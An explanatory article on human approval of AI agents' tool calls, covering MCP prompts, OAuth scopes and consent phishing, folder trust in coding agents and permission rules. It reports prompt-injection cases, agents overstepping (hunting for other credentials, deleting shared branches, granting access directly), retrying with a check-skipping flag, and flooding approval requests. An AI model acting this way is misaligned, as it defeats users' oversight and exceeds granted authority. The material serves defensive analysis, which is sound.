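# Human approval of AI agents' tool calls and consent fatigue

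## How a connected agent asks for approval

Human approval of tool calls is a safeguard for AI agents. Before an agent sends an email, runs a command or changes a file, the software around it pauses and asks a person to allow or refuse the action. Consent fatigue, also called approval fatigue, is the tendency to approve without review after many such requests. It weakens the safeguard, which depends on people's attention, but approvals can also fail in other ways.

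A language model by itself only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the usual result, in which the model suggests steps and the user carries them out, such as opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email. An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions outside the model that let it carry out such steps itself. A tool call is the agent's structured request to run a tool.

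The model only writes a request to call a function. A separate program, the host application, either carries out the request or doesn't. The host application also runs the agent, holds its connections to tools and displays the approval prompt, the dialog that asks the user to allow or refuse a proposed call. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is one such application.

Many hosts find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Under MCP, separate servers provide the tools, so a mail provider can write one server that works with every host that follows the standard. The project's main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to its July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

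### From the request to the sent email

Suppose a user types "email this report to my manager". The user had already connected a mail account to the host. During that setup, the mail provider showed a sign-in page and a list of the permissions the host requested, perhaps to read and send mail. The user agreed to those permissions, which did not refer to this report or the manager.

The host then asks the mail server what it offers, with a request called `tools/list`. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs that the tool expects. A careful server leaves out tools that the user's grant does not cover, so an account with read-only access might never show the agent a way to send. The host places the descriptions in front of the model, along with the user's message. The model finds the report, looks up the manager's address and writes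 a call, which under MCP would look roughly like this (the tool and its inputs are invented):

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "arguments": {
      "to": ["dana@example.com"],
      "subject": "Quarterly report",
      "body": "Hi Dana, here is the report.",
      "attachments": ["report.pdf"]
    }
  }
}
```

Whether a tool call is safe depends mostly on its arguments. The same email tool can leak data if the `to` field includes one extra address.

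Before running a tool call, the host checks it against stored permission rules, which specify whether to allow, deny or ask the user about calls that match a pattern. If a rule allows the call, it runs without a prompt. If a rule denies it, the host blocks the call and informs the model. If a rule requires approval, the host shows the user a prompt, typically with the tool's name, some or all of the arguments, and buttons to allow the call once, allow it from now on, or refuse it.

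Once the user approves, the host sends the call to the mail server. The server sends the email using the access the user granted at the start and returns a result, which the host passes back to the model. If the user refuses, the host reports to the model that the call did not run. The model then carries on with the task and may propose something else.

A server can also send the user a question in the middle of a call. It replies that it needs input, and the host shows the user the question, then repeats the original call with the answer attached. In the release announcement, the head of product at Supabase, a database company, says this can be used to confirm the cost of a new project before the tool creates it, or to confirm a query that would delete data.

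### What the standard asks for and what developers build

Very little of this is compulsory. In the specification's current revision, dated 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse calls. It also recommends that hosts ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks.

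In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for good reason, while "MUST" marks a requirement. The maintainers use "SHOULD" for approval, although elsewhere on the same page they use "MUST", for instance to tell hosts to distrust a server's notes about how its tools behave unless they trust the server. They add that the protocol prescribes no particular way of involving the user. A host that never asks can therefore still conform. The sentence about the human in the loop has been in the standard since its first revision, Model Context Protocol (2024). Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules the next revision for 30 March 2027.

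*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) catalogues 21 widely used agent products for coding, computer use and office work as of April 2026. Fifteen of them (71%) have runtime approval, in which users accept or reject individual operations while the agent works. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write rules.

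The survey's count of 15 could be incomplete because the three researchers worked from public documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and incident reports, and could miss anything a company keeps private. Two of them independently coded a random fifth of the material, and one coded the rest with spot-checks. A product counted if it shipped at least one such mechanism, so the count doesn't measure whether the mechanism is on by default, how often it fires or whether anybody reads it. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026), a later survey of 50 agent systems, rates 37 of the 38 systems in practical use at the first level or higher on its own scale for human approval, compared with 5 of 12 research runtimes. The two surveys use different samples and scales, so their counts don't show a trend.

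Wang and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion from their figures, that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe. That conclusion has held up less well than their count. When Anthropic announced auto mode on 24 March in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code still asked by default about every file write and every shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system). In auto mode, a model makes those decisions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it became the default on 14 August for new Claude Code sessions on the company's Pro, Max and Team plans. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. For many users a prompt before each action is now an exception, though Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty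 in a session.

### Connections, tools, calls and plans

"Approval" covers at least four different decisions, and the user with the report could meet all of them.

Approving a connection gives the host access to the mail account. The user decides once, before any task exists, and the decision covers every task that follows. It can also cover tools the server adds later, because MCP allows a server to change its list of tools.

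Approving a tool grants a standing permission, an approval given once that covers later calls within stated limits. A user who clicks "always allow" on `send_email` approves the function without restricting its arguments, so the agent can send the next email to anyone.

Approving one call also fixes its arguments, if the prompt shows all of them and the host runs the call exactly as shown. This is the narrowest of the four decisions and the most frequent. Wang and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks Claude Code to refactor an authentication module and gets dozens of prompts, one for each file write, shell command and external request.

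With plan approval, the agent lists the steps it intends to take before starting work, and the user accepts the list or sends it back. One decision replaces many, but it is less precise. For example, "send the report to Dana" doesn't specify which Dana or which version of the report. Users do seem to engage with plans. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission prompts. But users can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, which must explain some of the gap, so the figures don't show that plan approval catches more harm.

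### Why an agent proposes something harmful

An approval prompt can protect the user only when the agent proposes a call the user would not want. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, lists four reasons why agents propose such calls.

The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal and works towards it but takes a step the user never authorised. In one case from the company's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. In another, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase), and it issued a command to delete the shared remote copies when the user may have meant only the local ones.

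Honest mistakes look similar from outside, but they happen because the agent is wrong about the facts. For example, it believes that a shared resource is a test resource, or that somebody else's branch is its own. In the report example, it might pick the wrong Dana from the address book.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output so that an agent reading them will carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's. The report itself could contain an instruction in white text to copy an outside address.

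The fourth cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March that it was not seeing this in practice, though it evaluates every model for it. The company tuned its automated check to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes, because those were the cases its internal testing had produced.

Approval prompts can fail in different ways depending on why an agent makes an unsafe call. An overeager agent has no reason to disguise its call, so the prompt may well be accurate, but the call looks like reasonable problem-solving, and a user who wants the task finished will be inclined to approve it. An agent that is misaligned or under the influence of a prompt injection may undermine approval by misdescribing the call or finding a way around a refusal.

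### The chance that a prompt stops a harmful call

For a prompt to stop a harmful call, four things have to go right in order. Leaving aside calls that a deny rule blocks outright, give each a probability:

- *a*: the host raises a prompt for the call.
- *s*: the prompt truthfully shows what will run, including the harmful part.
- *r*: the user refuses.
- *h*: the refusal holds, so that the agent doesn't get the same result by another route or by asking again.

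The chance that the prompt stops the call is then

*P* = *a* × *s* × *r* × *h*

Each factor is conditional on the one before, so *s* is measured only over harmful calls that raised a prompt, *r* only over prompts that showed the harm, and *h* only over refusals. Multiplying the factors therefore doesn't require them to be independent. The formula does assume that users approve whenever the prompt does not show the harm. This is a little too pessimistic, because some people will refuse for other reasons. If users refuse a share *q* of the prompts that don't show the harm, the formula gains a second term, *a* × (1 − *s*) × *q* × *h*.

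As an invented example, suppose the host asks about 90% of harmful calls, 80% of those prompts are truthful, users refuse half of the calls that are truthfully described, and 95% of refusals hold. Then *P* is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.34, so about two in three harmful calls go through. Setting *q* to 0.1 raises *P* only to 0.36.

More careful users can raise *P* only to 0.68, even if they never miss a visible danger, because the other three factors limit it. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.9, a very large improvement in human attention, brings *P* to 0.62. But even with a perfect host and an agent that always respects a refusal, users who refuse half of the dangerous calls stop only half of them.

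In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a test attack in which only *s* fails. The user asks an agent to email a report to the boss. The compromised agent does so, but it adds a blind copy to an attacker's address and leaves the copy out of its otherwise truthful description of the email. If the prompt repeats that description, even an attentive user sees nothing to object to. The factor *s* also covers a call that changes after the user approves it, because the prompt did not show the call that ran. Kodathala and colleagues also point out that approval cannot stop effects that policy already allows, which is a failure of *a* in the formula. Their approvers were simulations and language models, so the experiments don't measure *r* for real people.

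Failures of *h* are easier to overlook. One agent in Anthropic's incident log ran a deploy command, failed an automatic check, and tried again with a flag that skips the check. An agent can bypass a person's refusal in the same way, or simply repeat the request. If a user refuses each request independently with probability 0.5, the chance of three refusals in a row is 0.125. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this kind of request flooding in seven of the agent runtimes they audited, and none of the seven limited it within a run.

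## OAuth consent screens and consent phishing

When the user in the report example connected a mail account, the host almost certainly used OAuth, a protocol that lets one application use an account held with another company without receiving the password. Websites relied on OAuth long before AI agents existed, so its weaknesses have already shown up in practice.

### From the sign-in page to the token

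The usual sequence has five steps:

1. The application sends the user's browser to the provider's own site, along with the application's registered identity and a list of scopes. In OAuth, a scope is a named permission that the provider has defined in advance, such as sending email.
2. The provider signs the user in, with a password and perhaps a second factor such as a code from a phone.
3. The provider shows a consent screen with the application's name and a description of each scope.
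4. If the user agrees, the provider sends the browser back with a short-lived code, which the application exchanges for an access token.
5. The application attaches the token to each request, and the provider checks only that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the request.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that a provider therefore cannot distinguish between actions that the scope permits. Access tokens usually expire quickly, but many applications also receive a refresh token, which they can use to get new access tokens without involving the user.

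A second factor protects the sign-in at step 2. The token is issued after sign-in, so requests that carry it don't trigger another code on the phone.

Changing the password may not help either, and the rules differ between providers and even between scopes. Google revokes tokens with mail scopes when the password changes, except those of applications built on its Apps Script platform, according to its *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid*, from the email and calendar service Nylas, explains that a grant covering only the calendar survives. Microsoft's *refresh tokens* shows that tokens held by "confidential clients" (applications that can keep a secret, typically because they run on a server) survive both a password change by the user and a reset by an administrator, so somebody has to revoke those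 tokens directly.

Few users will do that. Li, Tian and Jin (2026) report in *OAuthHub* that most providers cancel an application's access only after it has gone unused for six months, and that a few never do. An assistant that checks the mail every morning would never go unused that long, so the permission the user granted for emailing one report to one manager could still work years later.

### One folder, the whole mailbox

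Suppose an assistant has to total the receipts that a user keeps in one Gmail folder. Gmail calls its folders labels. These are the plausible scopes, with the descriptions from Google's developer documentation:

| Scope | What it allows | Would it do? |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.labels` | See and edit labels | No, it doesn't open messages |
| `gmail.metadata` | View labels and headers, without the body | No, the amounts are in the body |
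| `gmail.addons.current.message.readonly` | View messages while an add-on is running | No, the assistant has to work when no add-on is open |
| `gmail.readonly` | View messages and settings | Yes, for every message in the account |

None of the scopes on the list limits access to a single label. To total a user's receipts, the assistant has to request `gmail.readonly`, which also exposes medical letters and password-reset links. A developer can write code that reads only messages with the receipts label, but the provider doesn't enforce that limit. To email the total to an accountant, the assistant also needs `gmail.send`, which can't be restricted to one recipient.

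Li and colleagues installed 62 applications from Google's Workspace Marketplace and compared the permissions each requested with those its advertised functions seemed to need. Fifty of them (81%) asked for more than they needed. The researchers had no source code, so they inferred the need from descriptions, and two of them labelled the applications independently to limit bias. Much of the excess arises because the available scopes are too broad. For example, a travel feature that needs only flight confirmations must request access to all mail because Gmail offers no scope closer to that need.

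They also looked at when the applications needed data. Seven needed it once, at installation, 36 needed it when the user did something, and 19 needed it on a schedule. Almost none needed access at any time, which is what OAuth normally grants.

### Consent phishing

In consent phishing, an attacker registers an application and persuades people to authorise it on the provider's genuine page, whereas ordinary phishing imitates a sign-in page to steal a password. The usual advice to check the web address doesn't help, because the address is correct. The list of scopes can be accurate too. The attacker deceives users through the application's name or the story that brought them to the page.

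On 3 May 2017, Gmail users began receiving what looked like an invitation to a Google Doc, often from somebody they knew. The link led to Google's real authorisation service (Zdrnja, 2017, *OAUTH phishing against Google Docs*), but the application on the consent screen was the attacker's. Once a user agreed, the application sent the same message to that person's contacts, according to Google's *Protecting you against phishing*. Google ended the campaign within an hour and revoked the access. It said fewer than 0.1% of users were affected. Fordham University's *google provides explanation on recent google docs campaign* (2017) relayed an estimate that this could still mean about a million people.

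The 2025 campaign was slower and aimed at companies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes callers who posed as IT support and talked employees into authorising a "connected app", an outside program with access to the company's data in Salesforce, a customer-records service. The app was often an altered version of Salesforce's own bulk-export tool, and the attackers sometimes named it "My Ticket Portal" to match their story on the phone. They then copied customer records, and extortion demands followed, sometimes months later. In every case Google observed, the attackers manipulated people and used no flaw in Salesforce.

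Google was among the victims. In June 2025 attackers reached one of its Salesforce databases, which held contact details and notes for small and medium businesses, and took data before Google cut off access. A second authentication factor wouldn't necessarily have helped, since a caller can talk an employee through that prompt too. In another intrusion the victim had mistakenly granted access, but monitoring limited the loss because the victim noticed and revoked access after the attacker had taken about 10% of the data.

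### What the providers changed

Providers have mostly responded by checking applications before users see them, and by taking some decisions away from users.

After the 2017 attack, Google said it would tighten its rules for OAuth applications and watch suspicious ones more closely. It now sorts Gmail scopes into three tiers. Applications requesting "sensitive" scopes, such as `gmail.send`, go through extra verification. "Restricted" scopes, such as `gmail.readonly`, have their own verification, and developers who store or transmit that data on servers also need a security assessment. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers to justify each scope, and shows that reviewers sometimes ask them to replace a restricted Google Drive scope with `drive.file`, which covers only particular files. Gmail has no similar scope limited to one folder, so a reviewer could not ask the receipts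 assistant's developer to make the same change.

Verification makes it harder for a stranger to pass off a hostile application as a trusted one, but a legitimate AI assistant can pass every check and still follow an instruction hidden in an email.

With administrator consent, an organisation's IT staff decide whether an application may have certain permissions, and employees can only request them. Microsoft marks which permissions in Graph, its interface to Microsoft 365 data, require administrator consent. In 2025 it also changed the Microsoft 365 default so that ordinary users need an administrator's approval to give third-party applications access to their files and sites. For Salesforce, Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly advises organisations to let only a few trusted administrators authorise new apps and to consider keeping a list of approved ones. These restrictions would have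 stopped many of the phone attacks, because the employee who answered could not have authorised the app. They don't protect people with personal accounts, who have no administrator, and an administrator who approves an assistant for a whole company decides for everyone in it.

### When an agent holds the token

Under MCP, the host takes the application's place in the OAuth sequence. It obtains a token for each server that requires one and attaches it to the tool calls it sends to that server. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) reports that the standard recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when a task needs them.

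An OAuth token works the same way for an agent as for a conventional application, but the agent chooses its calls as it works instead of making requests that a developer settled in advance. Its choices depend partly on what it has just read, so an email from a stranger can influence them. With both `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send`, the agent can read any message and send its contents anywhere. Each scope is reasonable for a mail assistant, and if an email led the agent to leak data, the provider would see only authorised requests.

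Sharma and colleagues describe this as a difference between operators and operands. OAuth authorises an operator, such as "transfer money", even though the user authorised a specific operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". In their simulation, calls that used the same tool but changed the amount or the recipient all passed a scope-based check.

An agent can cause similar trouble without an attacker by doing more than it was asked. *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a Biometric Update article by a product developer, describes his test of an assistant built to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was tomorrow, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly. The article recommends giving the agent a credential that cannot make that change, so that the application blocks the attempt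 regardless of the agent's reasoning.

The software around the model could add the missing check on arguments, but often it doesn't. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) argues that common defaults treat showing the model a tool as permission for each call it makes with that tool. The paper audits three widely used toolkits (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit), all of which control which tools the model gets.

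Requesting scopes gradually, as MCP recommends, removes only part of the excess access unless scopes are also revoked after use. In *CreepScope*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) count one unit of exposure at each step for every permission that is usable but not needed. In a task with three steps that each need a different permission, granting all three at the start gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 units. Granting each on first use and keeping it gives 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each is granted on first use and expires after its step, the total is zero.

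Over 12 simulated workflows, the averages were 26 for granting everything at the start, 13 for granting on first use, and zero for expiry. But the first two policies each left 13 units of *stale* access, meaning permissions that had already served their purpose. In a separate test with Qwen2 7B, a small, now old model, a fake delivery receipt contained an instruction to send a second email to an outsider. The agent sent it in all nine runs under policies that kept the permission, and in none of the three where it had expired. The test covered one scripted mail task, and the expiring policy relied on advance knowledge of what each step would need, which a real host would have to guess.

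### Narrower grants

Two extensions to OAuth address parts of the problem, though neither specifies what a user should be able to delegate. Rich Authorization Requests let an application request a specific action on a specific resource, such as viewing one dashboard, instead of a broad scope. Banks can use the same approach to tie an approval to an exact payment. Token exchange lets an agent act for a user under its own identity, with both identities recorded, so the provider can distinguish the agent's calls from the user's in its logs and apply separate rules to agents.

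Rich requests would suit the receipts assistant if Gmail accepted them for labels. Li and colleagues explain that providers are slow to make such changes because they have to alter their interfaces, keep older applications working and give long notice before withdrawing anything. Sharma and colleagues doubt that the extension would be enough for agents. If each call needs its own detailed request, the user has to confirm every step again. Some values also don't exist when the user gives consent. For example, the amount for "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase" is unknown until Citi has returned the balance.

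Under their alternative, each server infers from the user's written task which calls to expect and refuses any others unless the user confirms them. On their own benchmark, this method accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. But it has two demanding requirements, that every participating service run a language model and that users state their tasks unambiguously.

MiniScope is less ambitious and could work with the scopes that exist today. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, place a program between the agent and the user's accounts. It holds the real tokens, so the agent never touches them. The agent submits a plan of calls, and MiniScope looks up which scopes would authorise each one. It then solves a small optimisation problem:

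minimise Σ cost(*v*) × *x*ᵥ

Here *x*ᵥ is 1 if the program selects scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and the selected scopes must together cover every call in the plan. Each scope is weighted by the number of different calls it would permit. If the selected scopes go beyond what the user has already granted, MiniScope prompts the user, who can allow them once, for the session or permanently.

In one MiniScope example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains a hidden instruction to delete the email afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope has to request full access to the mailbox. That request looks odd for a reply, and the user can refuse it.

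The solver found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than their listed tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, had scopes for 50 kinds of call but needed only 32, and it could modify and delete mail although it advertised only reading. These figures are from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on how freely the simulated user gave lasting permission. A language model wrote the requests, so the range is only a rough guide to how often real users would have to confirm them.

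MiniScope can't make a scope narrower than the provider defined it. For the receipts, it would still select `gmail.readonly`, and if an agent had permission to send email, MiniScope would not detect a message sent to the wrong person. Zhu and colleagues left finer control out of the basic design because they feared that more detailed prompts would get people into the habit of approving everything.

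A task doesn't always have a single minimal grant. Xu analysed the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish and found no single smallest grant for about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph and 3.2% on Google. To read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an agent could hold a scope that permits 286 kinds of call, some of which change data, or a read-only scope that permits 565 across many more services. MiniScope's rule would favour the first because it permits fewer calls, though a user worried about damage would want the second. Xu built the tasks from the tables, so the percentages don't measure how often real agents meet the problem. He suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which seems right for an administrator with time to compare them but optimistic for a user who just wants a task done.

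## Trusting a project folder and the settings inside it

OAuth limits what an agent can do in an account held with another company. A coding agent also works on files on the user's own computer, often in a repository (a folder of code and its history) that the user may have copied from a stranger. Many hosts therefore ask whether the user trusts the folder. That trust covers any agent settings the folder can contain, as well as the code.

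### What a repository can bring with it

Teams put agent settings in a repository so that everyone works the same way. For example, a shared rule that allows the test command saves each member from approving it separately. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads such settings from a folder named `.codex`, and Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the command line, reads them from `.gemini`. Depending on the host, they can include:

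- permission rules that let some calls run without a prompt
- MCP servers for the host to start or connect to
- hooks, which are scripts that run on events such as the start of a session
- custom commands, and skills that give the agent extra instructions

A project's settings often override the user's. OpenAI's *Config basics* places a trusted project's settings above the user's, and the configuration reference for Gemini CLI does the same. Whoever wrote the repository can therefore set part of the policy meant to protect the person who opens it. If the project's rules allow a call for which the user's rules require approval, the host shows no prompt, which is a failure of *a* in the earlier formula.

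Hooks and local servers also avoid approval, because the host starts them itself and their code can run before the model has proposed anything.

### Workspace trust in Visual Studio Code

Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, had a version of this problem before it had agents. Its tools and extensions could run a project's code automatically, so in 2021 the developers introduced workspace trust. A folder that the user hasn't trusted opens in Restricted Mode, where the user can read and edit files but the editor turns off or limits features that could run code. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* explains the reason for each restriction:

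| Feature | Why the editor restricts it |
|---|---|
| AI agents | Any file the agent reads could contain a prompt injection |
| Terminal | A shell can run code from the folder as it starts |
| Tasks | The repository defines them, and they can run scripts |
| Debugging | It can launch programs |
| Workspace settings | Some name a program for the editor to run |
| Extensions | Many run code, and a project's settings can misdirect them |

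One click lifts all of these restrictions for the folder and its subfolders. The editor keeps the folder on a list of trusted folders until the user removes it. Because the list records a location on disk, files added there later are trusted too. Even in Restricted Mode, a malicious extension that the user has already installed can ignore the restrictions.

Visual Studio Code originally showed a trust dialog for every new folder. In *Workspace Trust* (Visual Studio Code, 2021), the developers acknowledged complaints that the dialog was big and kept coming up. They had looked for a less intrusive design before settling on it. Since version 1.126, released in June 2026, new folders open by default in Restricted Mode with a banner, so users can read the code before they decide whether to trust the folder (Visual Studio Code, 2026).

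The same release removed a "Trust Parent" button. It looked just like the ordinary Trust button but applied to the whole parent folder, so users could easily trust more than they intended.

Other features now rely on that one click. The editor has an optional setting that automatically approves certain terminal commands. Visual Studio Code's *December 2025 (version 1.108)* release extended it to a project's npm scripts, which are named commands defined by the project's author. The developers reasoned that using agents already requires workspace trust. A user who trusted a folder to get a working terminal may not realise that the developers now treat the same answer as a reason to skip later prompts.

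### How other hosts ask

According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex ignores the configuration, hooks and rules in a project's `.codex` folder until the user trusts the project. The user's own settings still apply. *Permissions, Trust, and File-Edit Approvals* quotes the trust prompt from Codex's source code as "Do you trust the contents of this directory?"

Trusting a folder also changes how often Codex asks for approval later. In *Sandbox & approvals* (2025), an October copy of the Codex documentation, the agent starts out read-only and needs approval for every edit or command. Once the user trusts the folder, the default lets Codex write inside it, within a sandbox that limits which files its commands can reach. The sandbox also blocks network access by default, which makes it harder for a command to send out stolen data.

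Gemini CLI gives the user more information before asking whether to trust a folder. It scans the folder and lists the commands, servers, hooks, skills and changed settings it finds. It also flags dangerous settings, such as automatic approval of certain tools or a disabled sandbox. A user who refuses can still work in a "safe mode", which ignores the project's settings and doesn't connect to any MCP servers. In that mode, Gemini CLI asks before every tool call, including those the user normally allows automatically.

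Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders* describes the feature as off by default, but the configuration reference lists it as on, so it is unclear how many people get this protection. A user who wants it would need to check the setting.

Zed's *Worktree trust* explains that the code editor starts every project restricted, marks it with an icon in the title bar, and remembers between restarts if the user has trusted it. Vibe, the coding agent from the French company Mistral AI, lists the settings files it finds but doesn't analyse them. According to Mistral AI's *Safety approvals permissions*, a user who refuses to trust a folder gets the same question next time. Accepting ends the questions, so a user who is tired of being asked has a reason to accept.

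### When project code ran without consent

Claude Code also shows a trust dialog when it starts in a new folder. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes a bug that let versions before 1.0.111 run code from a project before the user had accepted the dialog. An attack required the user to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. Anthropic fixed the bug in 1.0.111, and users with automatic updates received the fix.

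*CVE-2025-59536* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10. An assessment attached to MITRE's entry on the day it was published, 3 October 2025, recorded no exploitation. The entry covers only code that ran before the user answered the dialog. The fix makes the dialog work as designed, but it can't protect a user who accepts a hostile folder.

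GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), a second advisory of the same kind, followed less than seven weeks later. Project code could again run before the user accepted the trust dialog, but only on machines with a particular package manager installed. Anthropic fixed this flaw too. A trust dialog protects the user only if nothing the host does beforehand can run the project's code, and two failures so close together suggest that this is hard to guarantee.

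Gemini CLI had a related problem in headless mode, where it runs without a person at the keyboard. Companies use this mode to review code that outsiders submit. Miggo's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* reports that, in this mode, earlier versions trusted the project folder and loaded its configuration and environment variables without asking anyone.

Since Google's fix, a headless run of Gemini CLI with folder trust on stops with an error in an untrusted folder unless the operator has explicitly told it to proceed. The operator therefore has to make that decision when setting up the automation, before any particular submission exists. An operator who skips the check for every submission brings back the old risk.

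In Codex, the dispute is about whether users understand what they accept. *OpenAI Codex PSA on Malicious Config Files*, by the security firm PromptArmor, argues that the trust dialog is misleading. The dialog warns about prompt injection, but accepting it also loads the project's configuration, which can run code immediately. A careful user might accept, planning to check each action the agent proposes, but the code may already have run by then. In Datadog Security Labs' own tests, a tool server supplied by a trusted project started before the user's first request.

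PromptArmor reported the risk and was told that Codex was working as intended, because the user had already accepted the risk. Whether such a report describes a vulnerability depends on what the vendor has promised to defend. The reply would be more persuasive if the dialog included a warning that accepting could run code from the project.

### Why the question is hard to answer

People often open an unfamiliar repository to find out what it does. If the host shows a trust prompt at startup, they have to decide before they can look. Visual Studio Code's new default helps by letting them look first, but they may not know where to look. Agent settings are often in folders whose names begin with a dot, which many file browsers hide, and a hook may only call a script elsewhere in the project.

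Trusting a folder also grants several unrelated permissions at once. Someone who wants the agent to explain code needs it to read files, but doesn't need it to start the project's servers or adopt the project's permission rules. In Visual Studio Code, the agent isn't available unless the user trusts the folder. Gemini CLI's safe mode is closer to what this user needs, although it turns off the user's own servers and custom commands as well as the project's.

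Refusing to trust a folder can defeat the purpose of opening it. In Visual Studio Code, refusing disables the agent and the terminal, and PromptArmor says Codex users must accept the dialog or quit. If, hypothetically, one repository in a thousand were hostile and users couldn't tell which, refusing every time would spoil 999 legitimate sessions to prevent one attack. Accepting could be reasonable for any one developer, but an attacker who reached thousands would still find victims.

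The wording of a trust dialog can also point users towards the wrong evidence. Visual Studio Code's dialog offers the answer "No, I don't trust the authors". But an honest author can accept a bad contribution or lose control of an account, and the user's trust in the folder would then cover anything added as a result.

### Limiting what a project can decide

A host can ignore certain settings in a project, even a trusted one. Codex ignores ten, including those that would redirect credentials, switch to another model provider or run notification commands. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* doesn't list approval policy, sandbox mode or MCP servers among the exclusions, so a trusted project can apparently still set all three. Gemini CLI has a mode that approves every action, but users can turn it on only from the command line, so a repository's settings file can't enable it. Gemini CLI's settings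 can still exempt named tools, or all the tools on one server, from confirmation.

A stricter host would let projects add restrictions but not remove them. A team could still block a dangerous command for everyone, but each member would have to add any "allow" rule to their own settings. The extra work seems worthwhile to prevent a stranger's repository from turning off prompts. This policy wouldn't be enough for hooks and servers, though, because they can do harm without changing any rule.

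For those, the host can ask about each item separately. For example, after the user trusts a project, Codex asks them to review each hook's exact definition before the hook can run. OpenAI applies the same review to hooks that come with plugins. Datadog found no such separate question for local tool servers, although they run code too. Separate questions are easier to answer than one question about a whole folder, but a project with many hooks would produce many questions, which could cause consent fatigue.

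A host can ask for approval again when files change, so that the user's earlier trust doesn't carry over to the new versions. Codex stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of each approved hook's definition. If the definition changes, the hash no longer matches and Codex skips the hook until the user reviews it, according to Codex中文官方文档, an unofficial Chinese translation of OpenAI's documentation. However, Datadog points out that the review covers only the definition, not the files it refers to. A hook defined as "run `check.py`" would keep its approval even if somebody rewrote `check.py`. To close this gap, the host would have to include the script in the hash, along with any project files the script loads.

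Organisations can also take some of these decisions away from the project and the user. In Gemini CLI, an administrator's settings file overrides the user's and the project's. It can disable the mode that approves everything, remove the "always allow" option and restrict which MCP servers the agent may use. GitHub (2026) added a managed settings file for its coding assistant, Copilot. The file works even on computers the organisation hasn't enrolled in device management.

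Managed settings are most useful for limits that should apply to every project, such as a ban on unknown tool servers. They help less with an unfamiliar repository whose build needs to run its own scripts, because the administrator can't know in advance whether those scripts are safe. People working on their own would have to rely on the host's defaults or open unfamiliar code on a separate machine that holds none of their passwords or private files.

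## Deciding which calls need a prompt

After the user has connected an account and trusted a folder, the host still has to decide whether to run each tool call, block it or show a prompt. Showing too few prompts lets harmful calls run unnoticed, which lowers *a* in the earlier formula, but showing too many gives users more reason to stop reading them.

### Allow, ask and deny

Claude Code sorts calls with allow, ask and deny rules. Each rule names a tool and can add a pattern in brackets, in which an asterisk stands for any text. The tool for shell commands is `Bash`, named after a common shell (the program that interprets typed commands). A developer might write these rules:

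```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny":  ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git clean *)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(git *)", "Bash(npm test *)"]
  }
}
```

`git push` uploads work to a shared copy of the code, `git clean` deletes files that Git isn't tracking, and `npm test` runs the project's tests.

Anthropic's documentation gives the order of precedence: Claude Code checks the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match decides. A more specific rule gets no priority over a general one. With the rules above, the results would be:

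| Proposed command | Matching rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `git commit -m "Fix login"` | Allow | Runs |
| `git clean -f` | Ask and allow | Prompt |
| `git push origin main` | Deny and allow | Blocked |
| `npm install express` | None | Prompt |
| `npm test && npm install express` | Allow for the first half only | Prompt |
| `npm test && git push origin main` | Deny for the second half | Blocked |

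The fourth result is for Manual mode. In this mode, Claude Code has a built-in list of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`, that it runs without asking, and it asks before running most others.

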